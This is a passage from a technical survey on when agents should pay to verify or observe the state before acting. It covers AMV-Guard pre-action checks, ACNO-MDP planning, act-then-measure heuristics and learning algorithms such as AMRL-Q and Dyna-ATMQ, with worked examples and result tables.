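| Always verify | 1.976 | 23.67% | 62.67% | 28.02% |
| EnvProbe | 2.018 | 49.00% | 87.00% | 52.19% |
| Static gate | 1.843 | 0% | 38.83% | 6.82% |
| AMV-Guard | 1.219 | 0% | 44.17% | 7.03% |

Neither AMV-Guard nor the static gate passed any harmful actions, so AMV-Guard's method of choosing checks one at a time doesn't explain that result. Both gates use the same estimates of error and the same rule for when an action is safe enough. Choosing checks one at a time cut spending on checks by 34 percent compared with the static gate and let a few more actions through.

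Always verifying cost more than AMV-Guard and still let harm through, because the policy can go ahead even when the remaining risk is too high. It runs the usable checks in order, cheapest first, until none are left or the budget runs out. It declines if a fact remains unknown or no check covers it, and otherwise goes ahead. Some of the checks in the test were right only 70 percent of the time, so they would miss three in ten outdated facts. With a possible loss of 100, a parcel agent with this policy would ship after a single "current" result, although declining would be better.

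Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *CASEL*, also found that errors got past checks in a simulation of 20-step tasks. Without checks, 32.76 percent of the tasks included at least one seriously harmful error, and with a check before every action, 15.47 percent still did. They assumed that a check leaves 42 percent of errors in place, so these figures don't show how well real checks work. The rate fell to 7.02 percent, with less than half the computation of checking everything, when the system could also try reversible actions in a sandbox and send the riskiest irreversible ones to a person. Under these assumptions, stronger safeguards on a few actions reduced serious errors more than a weak check on every action.

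In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues kept the action and the memory the same and changed only the size of the loss, with 500 cases at each of three levels. AMV-Guard ran checks in none of the low-loss cases, 15.8 percent of the medium ones and 62.8 percent of the high ones. EnvProbe always checked, and a rule based only on the age of the memory never did. At the highest level, AMV-Guard allowed no harmful actions, while EnvProbe allowed them in 45 percent of cases and the age rule in 66.4 percent. But at the medium level, AMV-Guard allowed harmful actions in 64.2 percent of cases, the same as a version that ignored the loss. AMV-Guard checked more often each time the loss increased, so the experiment supports the move from acting to checking but doesn't show the later fall in checking that the theory predicts.

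### How far the results go

The gate's score of 0 percent and the raw harm of 7.03 percent measure different things. The gate's score counts harmful actions that the gate approved from the agent's original proposals. It leaves out 40 of the 640 cases, in which the agent had misunderstood the request or planned the wrong action from the start. Raw harm, the figure a user would care about, covers all 640 cases and counts any executed action whose loss was above the threshold, whatever the cause. A shipping agent that confirms the address and then sends the wrong product would add to raw harm but not to the gate's score.

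The share of approved actions is low largely because two-thirds of the original proposals that counted towards the gate's score were harmful. AMV-Guard approved all the safe ones, and the rest of the 44.17 percent came from new proposals made after the gate had sent the first one back. In another 31.83 percent of cases the agent found that it no longer needed to act, and the gate declined the remaining 24 percent. Far fewer stored facts would be wrong in ordinary use, so this test can't show how often the gate would obstruct safe actions there.

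The zero also depends on the settings. It held in every run where the limit on expected loss was 0.5 or lower. At limits of 1 or 2, with any weight on the cost of checks, the gate performed no better than always proceeding.

AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, was a harder test. Wang and colleagues transferred only the part of the gate that decides when to check and when to stop, recalibrated it, and ran 100 tasks with both accurate and outdated memories. AMV-Guard again used less checking than the static gate, 2.09 against 2.66. But it let harmful actions through in 7.89 percent of cases and blocked almost 30 percent of the safe ones. It completed 28 percent of the tasks, compared with 30.5 percent for the static gate and 35.5 percent for an agent that always proceeded. Always verifying let harmful actions through slightly less often, in 6.32 percent of cases, but completed only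 11 percent of the tasks. With so few tasks, the differences in harm between the two gates and always verifying are well within the margin of error.

The researchers created all the outdated memories themselves and told the gate how reliable its checks were. A real agent would have to estimate that reliability, and the upper limit in the parcel case shows how much the estimate matters. The gate also can't check a fact it hasn't listed. When Wang and colleagues gave it actions from unfamiliar domains, it missed some relevant facts and let harmful actions through in 15 percent of cases.

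Someone also has to put values on the losses, and the thresholds people state can differ widely from calculated ones. De Rooij and colleagues report that most physicians say they would not treat a patient for tuberculosis if the probability of disease were below 20 to 50 percent. The threshold calculated from the harms of the disease and the treatment is 2 to 3 percent.

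## How often should an agent look when it acts many times?

When an agent acts repeatedly, its knowledge goes out of date as the world changes, so it may have to look again. But one look can also improve several later actions, so its value may extend beyond the next action. If the parcel customer has a monthly subscription, an answer from January is still fairly reliable in March, and learning in January that the customer has moved keeps later parcels from going to the old address.

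In an ACNO-MDP, the last state the agent saw and its actions since then determine its belief about the current state. Unless its rewards reveal something about the state, the agent learns nothing between looks that could change its plan. So as soon as it has looked, it can decide when to look next and what to do until then.

### How often to inspect a machine

Suppose a machine earns 1 per step while it is sound and nothing once it has broken down. A sound machine has a 10 percent chance of breaking down before the next step. The agent doesn't see what the machine earns, but can pay c for an inspection. If the inspection shows a breakdown, a technician repairs the machine at once, free of charge. The agent can't order a repair without an inspection.

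Right after an inspection the machine is certainly sound, so the next step earns 1. The step after that earns 0.9 on average, then 0.81, and so on. An agent that inspects every n steps earns 1 + 0.9 + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹ = 10(1 − 0.9ⁿ) between inspections and pays c once. Its average reward per step is

[10(1 − 0.9ⁿ) − c] / n

| Steps between inspections | Average reward at c = 0.5 | Average reward at c = 2 |
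|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | −1.000 |
| 2 | 0.700 | −0.050 |
| 3 | 0.737 | 0.237 |
| 4 | 0.735 | 0.360 |
| 7 | 0.674 | 0.460 |
| 8 | 0.649 | 0.462 |
| 9 | 0.625 | 0.458 |

The best interval is 3 steps when an inspection costs 0.5 and 8 steps when it costs 2. Small errors in the interval hardly matter. At a cost of 2, any interval from 6 to 10 steps gives at least 96 percent of the best average.

The agent should inspect as soon as another blind step would earn less than the best average. When an inspection costs 2, that average is 0.462 per step. The eighth step after an inspection earns 0.9⁷, or 0.478, on average, but the ninth would earn only 0.430, so the agent should inspect after the eighth.

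A rough formula also estimates the best number of steps between inspections. If the probability of a breakdown per step is a small λ, inspecting every n steps loses about λ(n − 1)/2 per step through undetected breakdowns, and the inspections cost c/n per step. The sum is lowest at n = √(2c/λ), so an inspection that costs four times as much should happen about half as often. For the two costs here, the formula gives 3.2 and 6.3 steps. It is too low at the higher cost because a machine that has already broken down can't break down again, so the loss from waiting levels off.

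The one-step rule, which values an inspection only by its effect on the next action, does badly here. An inspection can raise the next step's earnings by at most 1, so at a cost of 2 an agent following the rule never inspects, and it earns nothing once the machine eventually breaks down. At a cost of 0.5, the agent waits until the machine is more likely broken than not, which takes 7 steps, and earns 0.674 per step instead of 0.737. For any inspection cost below 10, the average amount a working machine earns before it breaks down, some inspection schedule is profitable.

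Reisinger and Tam solve a close relative of this problem with discounting. Their agent earns 1 whenever its setting matches the condition of the equipment. After each step the condition stays the same with probability p. Once it has changed, the setting is wrong until the agent looks and corrects it. If v(n) is the value of the agent's position n steps after its last look, then

v(n) = max{ pⁿ + γ v(n + 1), 1 − c + γ v(1) }

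The left-hand term is the value of acting for another step without looking, and the right-hand term is the value of looking now. With p = 0.9 and a discount factor of 0.95, it is still best to look every 3 steps when looking costs 0.5 and every 8 steps when it costs 2.

Reisinger and Tam's general model, in which the agent keeps the same action between looks, works the same way for any finite number of states and actions. It also covers gaps between looks that are longer than in any good plan. They have in mind patients who wait a long time for a scan in the British health service, and whose treatment may stop being right for them in the meantime. To compute the values, they force a look after some maximum number of steps, and prove that the results approach the true values as the maximum grows.

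If the agent had 4 possible actions and could vary them between looks, it would have 4¹⁰, or about a million, action sequences to choose from for a gap of 10 steps.

### The Bellman equations

A Bellman equation expresses the value of a choice as its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the position it leads to. An ACNO-MDP needs one such equation for measuring and one for not measuring. Let b be the agent's belief, R(b, a) the expected reward of action a under that belief, and b′ the belief that the forward step of the belief update predicts for the next state. Let V(b) be the value of holding belief b and acting as well as possible from then on, and V(s) the value of knowing for certain that the state is s. The values of taking action a with and without a measurement are

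Q(b, ⟨a, 1⟩) = R(b, a) − c + γ Σ_s′ b′(s′) V(s′)

Q(b, ⟨a, 0⟩) = R(b, a) + γ V(b′)

and V(b) is the highest of these values over all actions. If the agent measures, it will know which state it has reached, so the equation averages the values of the separate states. If it doesn't, it has to continue from the blurred belief b′.

Subtracting one equation from the other cancels the immediate reward and leaves the net value of measuring:

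γ [ Σ_s′ b′(s′) V(s′) − V(b′) ] − c

The bracketed term is the value of information for a single decision, with long-run values in place of the utilities of a final action. It can't be negative, because V is convex for the same reason as before. The discount factor appears because the measurement helps only from the next action onwards.

The one-step rule fails in the machine example because it leaves out most of what V contains. V(b′) accounts for all the further steps the agent might take without observing and every later measurement it might make. That makes V(b′) hard to calculate, since each blind step leads to a new belief.

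### How hard is exact planning?

Exact planning is extremely hard for POMDPs in general. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) that planning over a finite number of steps is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with reasonable memory but possibly enormous time. Krale, Koops and colleagues note in *Tighter Value-Function Approximations for POMDPs* (2025) that the problem is undecidable without a limit on the number of steps, so no algorithm can determine, for every POMDP, whether some policy achieves more than a given value.

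An ACNO-MDP is a special kind of POMDP, so planning in one could be easier than in POMDPs in general. It is easier when looking is free, because the problem is then an ordinary MDP, which computers can solve efficiently. At the other extreme, when a look costs more than it could be worth, the agent has to plan without observations. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that this problem is NP-complete over a finite number of steps, and nobody knows a fast method for NP-complete problems. Planning in ACNO-MDPs must be at least this hard, since it includes the case without observations.

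The problem is also in NP if the number of steps is moderate and the agent learns nothing from its rewards, because a computer can then quickly calculate how much reward the agent would earn by following a given policy. The policy can be written as a table with one row for each state and time at which the agent might look. Each row lists the actions to take until the next look. In a general POMDP, by contrast, the policy may need a different instruction for every possible history of observations.

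Undecidability carries over. The proof by Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003) starts from devices that receive no observations, so it also covers agents for which the penalty for looking is too high. But it rules out only a method that solves every problem exactly. With a discount factor of 0.95, everything after the first 100 steps counts for less than 1 percent of the maximum return, so a long finite plan can come as close to the best value as needed. The practical obstacle is the number of blind plans.

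The general problem is still hard when the looks are fixed in advance. *Scaling Observation-aware Planning in Uncertain Domains* (Zvizdenco, Bosquetti and colleagues, 2026) studies where to install a limited number of sensors before an agent starts work. In a three-by-three grid, two sensors let the agent reach its goal in 2.25 steps on average, as fast as with a sensor in every square. Finding the best arrangement is undecidable in general, and NP-complete if the agent must always respond to the same observation with the same action.

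### The act-then-measure heuristic

Krale and colleagues avoid most of this computation with a heuristic that chooses the control action and the measurement separately. It relies on the underlying MDP, the same problem with free and perfect observations. Let Q_MDP(s, a) be the value of taking action a in state s and then acting optimally in that MDP. The agent can calculate these values before it starts. At each step it then does the following:

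1. It chooses the control action a with the highest average value under its belief, Σ_s b(s) Q_MDP(s, a).
2. It predicts the next belief b′ that this action leads to.
3. It calculates the measuring value of b′ and measures if that value is zero or more.
4. It carries out the action. If it has measured, it now knows the state. If not, its new belief is b′.

The first step comes from QMDP, an older POMDP method that fully accounts for the agent's present uncertainty but assumes that all uncertainty will vanish after the next action. Since measurements only affect later uncertainty, the agent can ignore them when it chooses what to do.

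To derive the measuring value, suppose the agent has to take one more action after this one before its uncertainty disappears. If it measures now, it can choose that action to suit the state it has reached:

R(b, a) − c + γ Σ_s′ b′(s′) max_a′ Q_MDP(s′, a′)

If it doesn't measure, it has to choose one action for all the states it might have reached:

R(b, a) + γ max_a′ Σ_s′ b′(s′) Q_MDP(s′, a′)

The measuring value is the difference:

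MV = −c + γ [ Σ_s′ b′(s′) max_a′ Q_MDP(s′, a′) − max_a′ Σ_s′ b′(s′) Q_MDP(s′, a′) ]

Krale and colleagues first define the measuring value using the heuristic's own long-run values. Calculating these can take too much computation, so they suggest using the MDP values instead, as this section does.

The formula accounts for only one blind action. Krale, Simão and colleagues (2023) state this assumption in a follow-up, *Robust Active Measuring under Model Uncertainty*. The agent chooses control actions as if uncertainty will be gone after one step, and measurements as if it will be gone after two. This simplification makes the method fast enough for large problems. They ran a version of it on a simulated drone with 39,204 states and 25 actions.

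For the machine, the formula gives the same answer as the one-step rule, apart from the discount. It assumes the agent sees the state for free after one blind step. That step loses at most 1, so the agent never measures at a cost of 2. Krale and colleagues expected the MDP values to make the measuring value too high and cause too many measurements. Here the MDP values make the measuring value too low, because the agent would stay uncertain for many steps without measuring.

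### When a bad reading means paying again

Even a decision that looks like a one-off can depend on later measurements. In a test problem that Krale and colleagues designed, the agent starts in state s₀ and makes an attempt that succeeds with probability p = 0.8. It then either submits the result, which earns 1 after a success and 0 after a failure, or returns to s₀ and tries again. It can't tell a success from a failure unless it measures, which subtracts c from its reward. There is no discounting.

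An agent that never measures submits its first attempt and earns 0.8 on average. If there were no second attempt and the agent could choose the right action for whichever state it found, measuring would change its return from 0.8 to 1 − c, which is an improvement when c is below 0.2.

In the real problem, a bad reading sends the agent back to the start, where it has to make another attempt and pay for another measurement. The value W of measuring every attempt is therefore

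W = −c + p × 1 + (1 − p) W

which gives W = 1 − c/p. An attempt succeeds 80 percent of the time, so the agent needs 1.25 attempts on average and pays 1.25c. Measuring is better than handing in the first attempt if

1 − c/p ≥ p, or c ≤ p(1 − p) = 0.16

If measuring costs 0.18, an agent that relies on the single-decision calculation will measure and earn 0.775 on average, although it could earn 0.8 by never measuring. Looking only one step ahead makes the agent measure too often here, because it overlooks the later costs that a measurement leads to, whereas in the machine example it made the agent inspect too rarely.

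### How much the heuristic can lose

Krale and colleagues prove that the heuristic's expected return falls short of the best possible by at most

Σ_t γᵗ c = c / (1 − γ)

which is the cost of measuring at every step forever. The proof needs a comparison with two other agents.

An agent that sees every state for free after each action has an expected return of V₀. No agent that has to pay can do better, because free information can't lower the return an agent can achieve. An agent that chooses its actions the same way as the first but pays for a measurement at every step earns V₀ − c/(1 − γ).

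The last step is to show that the heuristic does at least as well as the agent that always measures. Both choose control actions by the same rule, so they can differ only when the heuristic skips a measurement. Suppose it skips one and then measures at every later step. The later costs are the same as if it had not skipped, so they cancel, and skipping changes the return by exactly the negative of the measuring value. The heuristic skips only when the measuring value is negative, so skipping once increases the return. The same argument applies to every later measurement it skips. The heuristic's return is therefore at least V₀ − c/(1 − γ), and the best possible return is at most V₀.

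The bound is useful only if the cost of measuring is very small compared with the reward at stake. In one experiment, Krale and colleagues use a grid in which the agent earns 1 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise. A measurement costs 0.05 and the discount factor is 0.95, so the bound is 0.05/(1 − 0.95) = 1. This equals the whole reward, so the bound guarantees nothing. At a cost of 0.005, it would limit the loss to 0.1.

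Krale and colleagues use a counterexample to show that no tighter bound holds for every problem. The agent chooses between two actions. The first leads to a state where it never needs to measure, and the second leads at random to one of two states that call for different actions. The second would be better by a tiny amount if observations were free, so an agent following the heuristic takes it. It then does best to measure at every step, and the costs add up to the full c/(1 − γ).

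For example, a shop might choose between a plain machine that earns 0.99 per step and a sensitive one that earns 1, but only if its setting matches the current conditions. The conditions change at random between two types at every step, and a look costs 0.3. With the sensitive machine, guessing the setting earns 0.5 per step on average and looking every time earns 0.7, so the plain machine is better. But the heuristic chooses the sensitive machine because it compares 1 with 0.99 and leaves out the cost of looking. With a discount factor of 0.95, it earns about 5.8 less in total than the plain machine would. The bound on this loss is 6.

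When looking has a cost, the best action may also differ from both the best action with free looks and the best action with none. *Online Planning in POMDPs with State-Requests* (Avalos, Bargiacchi and colleagues, 2024) describes a problem with two opening moves. The first returns 10 if the agent looks twice afterwards and 5 if it never looks. The second returns 9 and needs only one look. An agent would choose the first move if looks were free or if it couldn't look at all. But if each look costs 2, the first move is worth 10 − 4 = 6 and the second is worth 9 − 2 = 7. The second move is best at any cost between 1 and 4 per look.

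QMDP makes a different mistake when the agent can put off acting. In an example from *Tighter Value-Function Approximations for POMDPs*, the agent doesn't know which of two equally likely states it is in. It can guess, earning 1 if it is correct, or wait. It never gets any observations, so it should guess immediately, which earns 0.5 on average. But QMDP assumes that the agent will know the state after waiting. With a discount factor of 0.95, it therefore values waiting at 0.95, and the agent waits forever.

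Letting the agent look, with a penalty of 0.1, doesn't help the heuristic here. The best plan is to wait once, look and then guess, for a return of 0.95 − 0.1 = 0.85. An agent following the heuristic also waits, but its measuring value is −0.1 + 0.95 × (1 − 0.95), or about −0.05, so it doesn't look. The formula treats an agent that skips the look as if it could wait once more and then see the state without a penalty, losing only 5 percent. The calculation is the same at the next step, so the agent never looks or guesses, and its return is zero.

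These failures all arise because the MDP values are optimistic. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) proves that a QMDP update never gives a lower value than the exact update. The heuristic loses nothing when the starting state is known and actions have certain outcomes, because there is nothing to measure. *From POMDP Theory to Deep RL with Particle Filters* (2026) tests QMDP on two small POMDPs. QMDP matched the best possible score of 4.586 on a variant of the standard Tiger problem, but scored 5.54 on a task that required active sensing, where the best possible score was about 7.45.

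### Planners that take the price of looking into account

The obvious remedy is to search further ahead, so that the agent accounts for later looks and their costs when it chooses an action. In the active-sensing task, a planner that searched two steps ahead scored up to 7.30, close to the best possible. A deeper search helps only with enough computation. With the same number of samples per action at each level, a three-step search scored 5.69 under one way of distributing samples, compared with 6.37 for a two-step search. Under another, it scored 6.74, compared with 6.96.

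Avalos and colleagues built AEMS-SR, a planner for problems in which the agent receives noisy observations for free and can pay to see the exact state before it acts. An ordinary planner explores a tree of possible futures, and each paid look adds a branch for every state the agent might find. But once the agent knows the state, it no longer matters how it got there. AEMS-SR therefore uses one shared node for all the branches where the agent sees the same state, which turns the tree into a graph with loops.

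AEMS-SR keeps an upper and a lower bound on the value of each belief. It repeatedly expands the part of the graph that contributes most to the gap between the bounds for the agent's current belief. Given enough time, it comes within any chosen distance of the best possible return. It therefore has no built-in loss, unlike act-then-measure.

The fast informed bound, a common upper bound, assumes that the agent sees each state one step late. An agent that can pay to see the state immediately may do better than the bound. For example, suppose the state changes at random between two values, and the right action for the current state earns 1 while the wrong one loses 1. Seeing the state one step late doesn't help, so the bound puts the value of all future steps at zero. But an agent that looks at every step, paying 0.1 each time, earns 0.9 per step. Avalos and colleagues corrected this by adding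 the option of a paid look to the bound's calculation.

They compared AEMS-SR with POMCP, a widely used planner that samples possible futures at random, and AEMS, the tree-based planner that AEMS-SR extends. In the delivery task, a robot has to find out which of several corridors contains the next package, and each look costs 0.1. In Tag, the robot chases a moving target, and each look costs 1. These are the average returns with one second of planning per decision.

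| Planner | 3 corridors | 5 corridors | 7 corridors | Tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POMCP | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.93 | −17.47 |
| AEMS | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.94 | −5.35 |
| AEMS-SR | 2.50 | 1.45 | 0.94 | −4.50 |
| AEMS-SR, updating its bounds | 2.03 | 2.21 | 2.16 | −4.53 |

In the delivery task, a return just under 1 means the robot left the room at once without delivering anything. It always did this under POMCP and AEMS. With three corridors, AEMS-SR expanded about 20,000 beliefs per decision and AEMS only 152, which explains most of the difference. With seven corridors, the robot also left at once under AEMS-SR, unless the planner used what it had learned about known states to tighten its bounds as it ran. With three corridors, this change lowered the return from 2.50 to 2.03, although it narrowed the gap between the bounds.

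Avalos and colleagues didn't compare AEMS-SR with act-then-measure, so their results don't show how much the extra search gains over the simpler method. Their largest problem had 842 states, far fewer than the simulated drone's 39,204. The choice between the two methods therefore depends partly on the size of the problem. Search can find policies that avoid expensive looks, but it already needed help in the seven-corridor task, which has 541 states.

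Other planners improve the estimates that guide their search. *Heuristics for Partially Observable Stochastic Contingent Planning* (2024) introduces an estimate that includes the cost of long sequences of information-gathering actions. It takes longer to compute than QMDP values, but is worth the time in tasks where the agent must gather a lot of information. *Tighter Value-Function Approximations for POMDPs* replaces the fast informed bound, which assumes the agent learns the state one step late, with a bound that assumes a two-step delay. In the guessing example, this lowers the estimated value of waiting from 0.76 to 0.61, still above the true value of 0.5. On many standard problems, the tighter bounds helped a leading planner reach good solutions sooner.

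Some recent planners use the value of information to reduce computation rather than observation costs. *Leveraging the Value of Information in POMDP Planning* describes VOIMCP, which gives every action a second version whose observation the planner ignores. With 5 actions and 10 possible observations, a full three-step search considers 50³ = 125,000 histories, while a search that ignores all observations considers only 5³ = 125. VOIMCP uses observations at a given belief only if they improve the estimated value by more than a fraction κ. This structure is almost the same as an ACNO-MDP's, but κ represents planning effort rather than an observation cost, and the agent receives every observation whether or not the planner considers it.

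VOIMCP earned more than the other planners in all three of its test problems, one of which had about 1.5 million possible observations. In one of the problems, even a planner that ignored every observation beat a standard planner, because it could search much further ahead. The worst planner in all three favoured actions with highly varied observations, whether or not these helped it earn rewards. This agrees with the earlier result that information gain is a poor guide to the value of an observation.

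VOIMCP's guarantee has the same weakness as act-then-measure's. If rewards lie between −R and R, its loss over a long horizon is at most κR/(1 − γ)². With a discount factor of 0.95 and κ = 0.1, that is 40R, as large as the difference between the best and worst possible returns. VOIMCP may also keep choosing the versions that ignore observations if a short search doesn't reveal their value. *Open-loop POMDP Simplification and Safe Skipping of Replanning with Formal Performance Guarantees* (2026) takes a similar approach, mixing blind sequences of actions with steps at which the planner considers observations.

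## How can an agent learn when to look in an unfamiliar environment?

A planner can work out when to look only if it knows how likely each action is to lead to each state. In an unfamiliar environment, the agent has to learn these probabilities from its own observations, so it may have to look even when doing so won't help it choose its next action.

Suppose inspecting the machine from the previous section costs 2, and the agent doesn't know whether the chance of a breakdown is 10 percent or 2 percent per step. At 10 percent, it should inspect every 8 steps, as before. At 2 percent, it should inspect every 16 steps, which earns 0.738 per step, compared with 0.683 if it keeps inspecting every 8. Each inspection shows whether the machine is working now, which soon goes out of date, but it also gives the agent evidence about the breakdown rate that helps with every later decision about when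 to inspect.

Krale and colleagues call a measurement exploitative if the agent makes it to choose its next actions better, and exploratory if the agent makes it to improve its model of the environment. Exploratory measurements lose their value as the model improves, while exploitative ones stay useful for as long as actions have uncertain outcomes. A good learning algorithm should therefore phase out only the exploratory measurements, but AMRL-Q, an early attempt, phases out both kinds.

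### Why AMRL-Q stops looking

Bellinger and colleagues introduced the AMRL-Q algorithm in 2020 with their "active measure" framework. It builds on Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a table estimating Q(s, a), the long-run value of each action in each state. After every step, Q-learning moves the relevant entry part of the way towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state.

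AMRL-Q doubles the table so that every control action has one entry for taking it with a measurement and one for taking it without. It also counts the transitions the agent has measured. When the agent doesn't measure, it guesses the next state from these counts and carries on as if the guess were correct. The entries with a measurement start at a small positive value, typically 0.1, and the others start at zero, so the agent measures a lot at first.

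This worked where the outcomes of actions were certain. In a chain of 11 states, AMRL-Q replaced all its measurements with estimates in fewer than 30 episodes. In frozen lake, a grid where the agent must reach a goal without falling through a hole in the ice, it made 10.5 measurements per episode, compared with 14 for ordinary Q-learning, which measures at every step. However, AMRL-Q took a longer route, averaging 18.5 steps instead of 14.

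The trouble starts when outcomes are random. As Krale and colleagues describe the algorithm, it updates both entries for an action after every step, using the same reward and the same next state:

Q(s, ⟨a, 1⟩) moves towards r − c + γ max Q(s′, ·)

Q(s, ⟨a, 0⟩) moves towards r + γ max Q(s′, ·)

In AMRL-Q, the targets for acting with and without a measurement differ only by the measurement cost c. Once the initial values no longer affect the estimates, the entry without a measurement is always higher, so the agent never measures, however small c is. The correct difference, given by the Bellman equations in the previous section, also includes the value of the information. AMRL-Q sets that value to zero because it evaluates a step without a measurement as if the agent would know which state it had reached.

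Guessing a single state makes the problem worse. Krale and colleagues give the example of an action that can lead to any of N states, one of them very slightly more likely than the rest. If N is 100, an agent that assumes it has reached the most likely state is wrong about 99 times in 100. Bellinger and colleagues tested an agent on a lake with slippery ice and had to raise the starting value for measuring to 10 to give the model time to settle. The agent then began to give up measuring after about 1,000 episodes. A higher starting value only delays the point at which the agent stops measuring.

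### Paying to see everything first

Nam and colleagues' Observe-then-Plan algorithm separates learning from planning. It pays to observe at every step for a fixed number of episodes, while a standard exploration method for MDPs steers the agent towards states and actions it has rarely tried. The algorithm uses these observations to estimate the transition probabilities and rewards. A POMDP planner then uses the estimates to decide when to observe from then on. The estimates still apply when the agent skips observations, because a control action affects the world in the same way whether or not the agent observes the result.

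They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm comes within ε of the best possible return per episode after a number of episodes that grows no faster than

S⁵ A² H⁵ R_max³ ι⁴ / ε³

where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, H the number of steps in an episode, R_max the largest reward, and ι a logarithm of S, A, H, 1/δ and 1/ε. This was a real theoretical advance. Earlier guarantees for learning in POMDPs assumed that every observation carries some information about the state, which is false when the agent can choose to receive a blank.

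However, the bound is useless for estimating how much exploration an agent needs. Nam and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated patient with sepsis, described by 720 possible states. The first factor in the bound alone is then 720⁵, or about 2 × 10¹⁴, while the exploration phase in the experiment lasted 1,000 episodes. The experiment shows that the worst-case bound was far too high for this problem, but because the algorithm explored for much less time than the bound requires, the theorem doesn't cover what it did in the test.

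In the simulator, the agent can switch antibiotics, blood-pressure drugs and ventilation on or off at each of five steps. It earns a reward of 1 if the patient is discharged, 0 if the patient dies and 0.25 for any other step. With an observation cost of 0.1, Observe-then-Plan earned 0.754 on average, while an agent that always observed earned 0.492. A policy that kept the patient alive in the unit for all five steps would have earned 0.693.

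That last figure implies a discount factor of 0.7, at which five looks cost 0.28 in total. Without this cost, the agent that always observed would have earned up to 0.77, so its low score came from the cost of looking, not from poor treatment. Observe-then-Plan's lead over the passive policy was only 0.061. The averages come from three random seeds, and Observe-then-Plan scored slightly lower (0.740) when looks cost half as much. An optimal policy can't do worse when looks cost less, so part of these differences must be due to chance or the approximate planner. The comparison also included no agent that never looks after training, so it doesn't show how much the well-timed looks contributed.

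The scores exclude the cost of the exploration phase. With these observation costs, observing constantly for a thousand episodes costs up to 277. At a gain of 0.061 per patient over the passive policy, recovering that amount would take about 4,500 further patients. Nam and colleagues acknowledge that their kind of guarantee ignores such costs and suggest that later work should count the losses at every stage of learning. They also tried a version that plans from the start and updates its model whenever the agent happens to observe twice in a row. It earned more during the first 1,000 episodes but ended at 0.602, below the passive policy.

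### Dyna-ATMQ

Krale and colleagues built Dyna-ATMQ to learn with the act-then-measure heuristic. The agent measures if either of these conditions holds:

- It is certain of its present state and has measured the result of this action there fewer than 20 times.
- The measuring value, calculated with the values it has learned so far, is zero or more.

The first condition produces exploratory measurements, and the second produces exploitative ones. The agent has to be certain of its present state because it can count a transition only if it knows the states where the transition began and ended.

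When the agent doesn't measure, it assigns a probability to each state it may have reached. It then updates the values of all these states, each in proportion to its probability. To encourage exploration, the algorithm gives rarely measured actions a bonus that fades over the first 20 tries. After each real step, it makes 25 practice updates on transitions drawn from its learned model, a technique called Dyna. ATMQ is the same algorithm without the practice updates.

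The first test used the problem from the previous section in which an attempt succeeds 80 percent of the time and the agent can't tell a success from a failure without measuring. The best possible results follow from the formulas in that section. Each cell shows the average return, with the number of measurements per episode in brackets.

| Method | Cost 0.05 | Cost 0.10 | Cost 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
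| Best possible | 0.94 (1.25) | 0.88 (1.25) | 0.80 (0) |
| Dyna-ATMQ | 0.93 (1.34) | 0.86 (1.14) | 0.82 (0.16) |
| ATMQ | 0.94 (1.30) | 0.76 (0.50) | 0.78 (0.11) |
| Observe-then-Plan | 0.94 (1.18) | 0.81 (0) | 0.79 (0) |
| AMRL-Q | 0.82 (0) | 0.80 (0) | 0.78 (0) |

Each figure averages 250 episodes, so chance can move it by a few hundredths, which is why some exceed the best possible return. At a cost of 0.10, Observe-then-Plan had stopped measuring, although measuring would have returned about 0.07 more per episode. Krale and colleagues tested a wider range of costs and found that every method stopped measuring before the cost reached 0.16, the point at which measuring is no longer worthwhile. They suggest that small errors in the learned values cause this. Such errors do little harm near that point, since at a cost of 0.15 the return is 0.81 with measuring and 0.80 without.

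The methods were also tested on three versions of a four-by-four frozen lake, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and a deduction of 0.05 for each measurement. When moves were deterministic, every method scored 1.00 without measuring. On the semi-slippery lake, a move goes in the intended direction but has an even chance of covering two squares instead of one. ATMQ scored 0.75 there and Dyna-ATMQ 0.65, both with just under three measurements per episode. Observe-then-Plan and AMRL-Q never measured and scored about 0.40. Before deductions, ATMQ's score was about 0.88, which means it reached the goal in about 88 percent of episodes, more than twice as often as the methods that never measured.

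On the fully slippery lake, a move is equally likely to go in the intended direction, to its left or to its right, and no method scored above 0.04. This may be partly because the reward for reaching the goal offsets only 20 looks, and an agent that goes sideways on two moves out of three may need more.

Dyna-ATMQ also scales poorly to larger problems. On the small lake, 20 exploratory measurements for each of 4 moves in 16 squares make at most 1,280 looks, enough to cancel the reward from reaching the goal 64 times. For the sepsis simulator, with 720 states and 8 combinations of treatments, the same rule would allow up to 115,200 looks. On semi-slippery lakes, the returns of both ATMQ versions dropped quickly as the lakes grew, but they stayed above zero on much bigger lakes than AMRL-Q's did. Observe-then-Plan took too long to run on these larger lakes.

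### Neural networks instead of tables

A table can't hold a row for every state when the state is a set of continuous quantities, such as a pole's angle and speed. Nam and colleagues' ACNO-A2C instead uses neural networks to summarise the history and choose actions. It represents the agent's belief as a set of guesses at the state, called particles. When the agent observes, the algorithm sets every particle to the true state. Otherwise, a learned model randomly samples each particle's next state. On a pole-balancing task and a simulated mountain hike, ACNO-A2C found its best policy in almost half the time of a general deep-learning method for POMDPs. An agent that always observed learned as fast or faster, but its final policy was worse after counting the penalties for observing.

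*Balancing Information with Observation Costs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bellinger, Drozdyuk and colleagues, 2021) changes the environment and leaves the learning algorithm as it is. An agent that doesn't measure receives the last state it measured, with a flag marking it as stale, so any standard deep-learning agent can learn when to measure. In pole balancing, where a perfect episode earns 200 before deductions, the agent learned to measure at every other step. When each measurement deducted 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, its best returns were about 190, 180 and 170, compared with 180, 160 and 140 for measuring at every step.

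After two blind steps, the agent receives the same input as after one, the old state and the stale flag. A fixed policy responds the same way to the same input, so the agent can only learn to measure after one blind step or to keep making the same blind choice until the episode ends. This probably explains why, in later tests, the agent stopped measuring for good towards the end of some episodes, even when it then missed its goal, which surprised Bellinger and colleagues.

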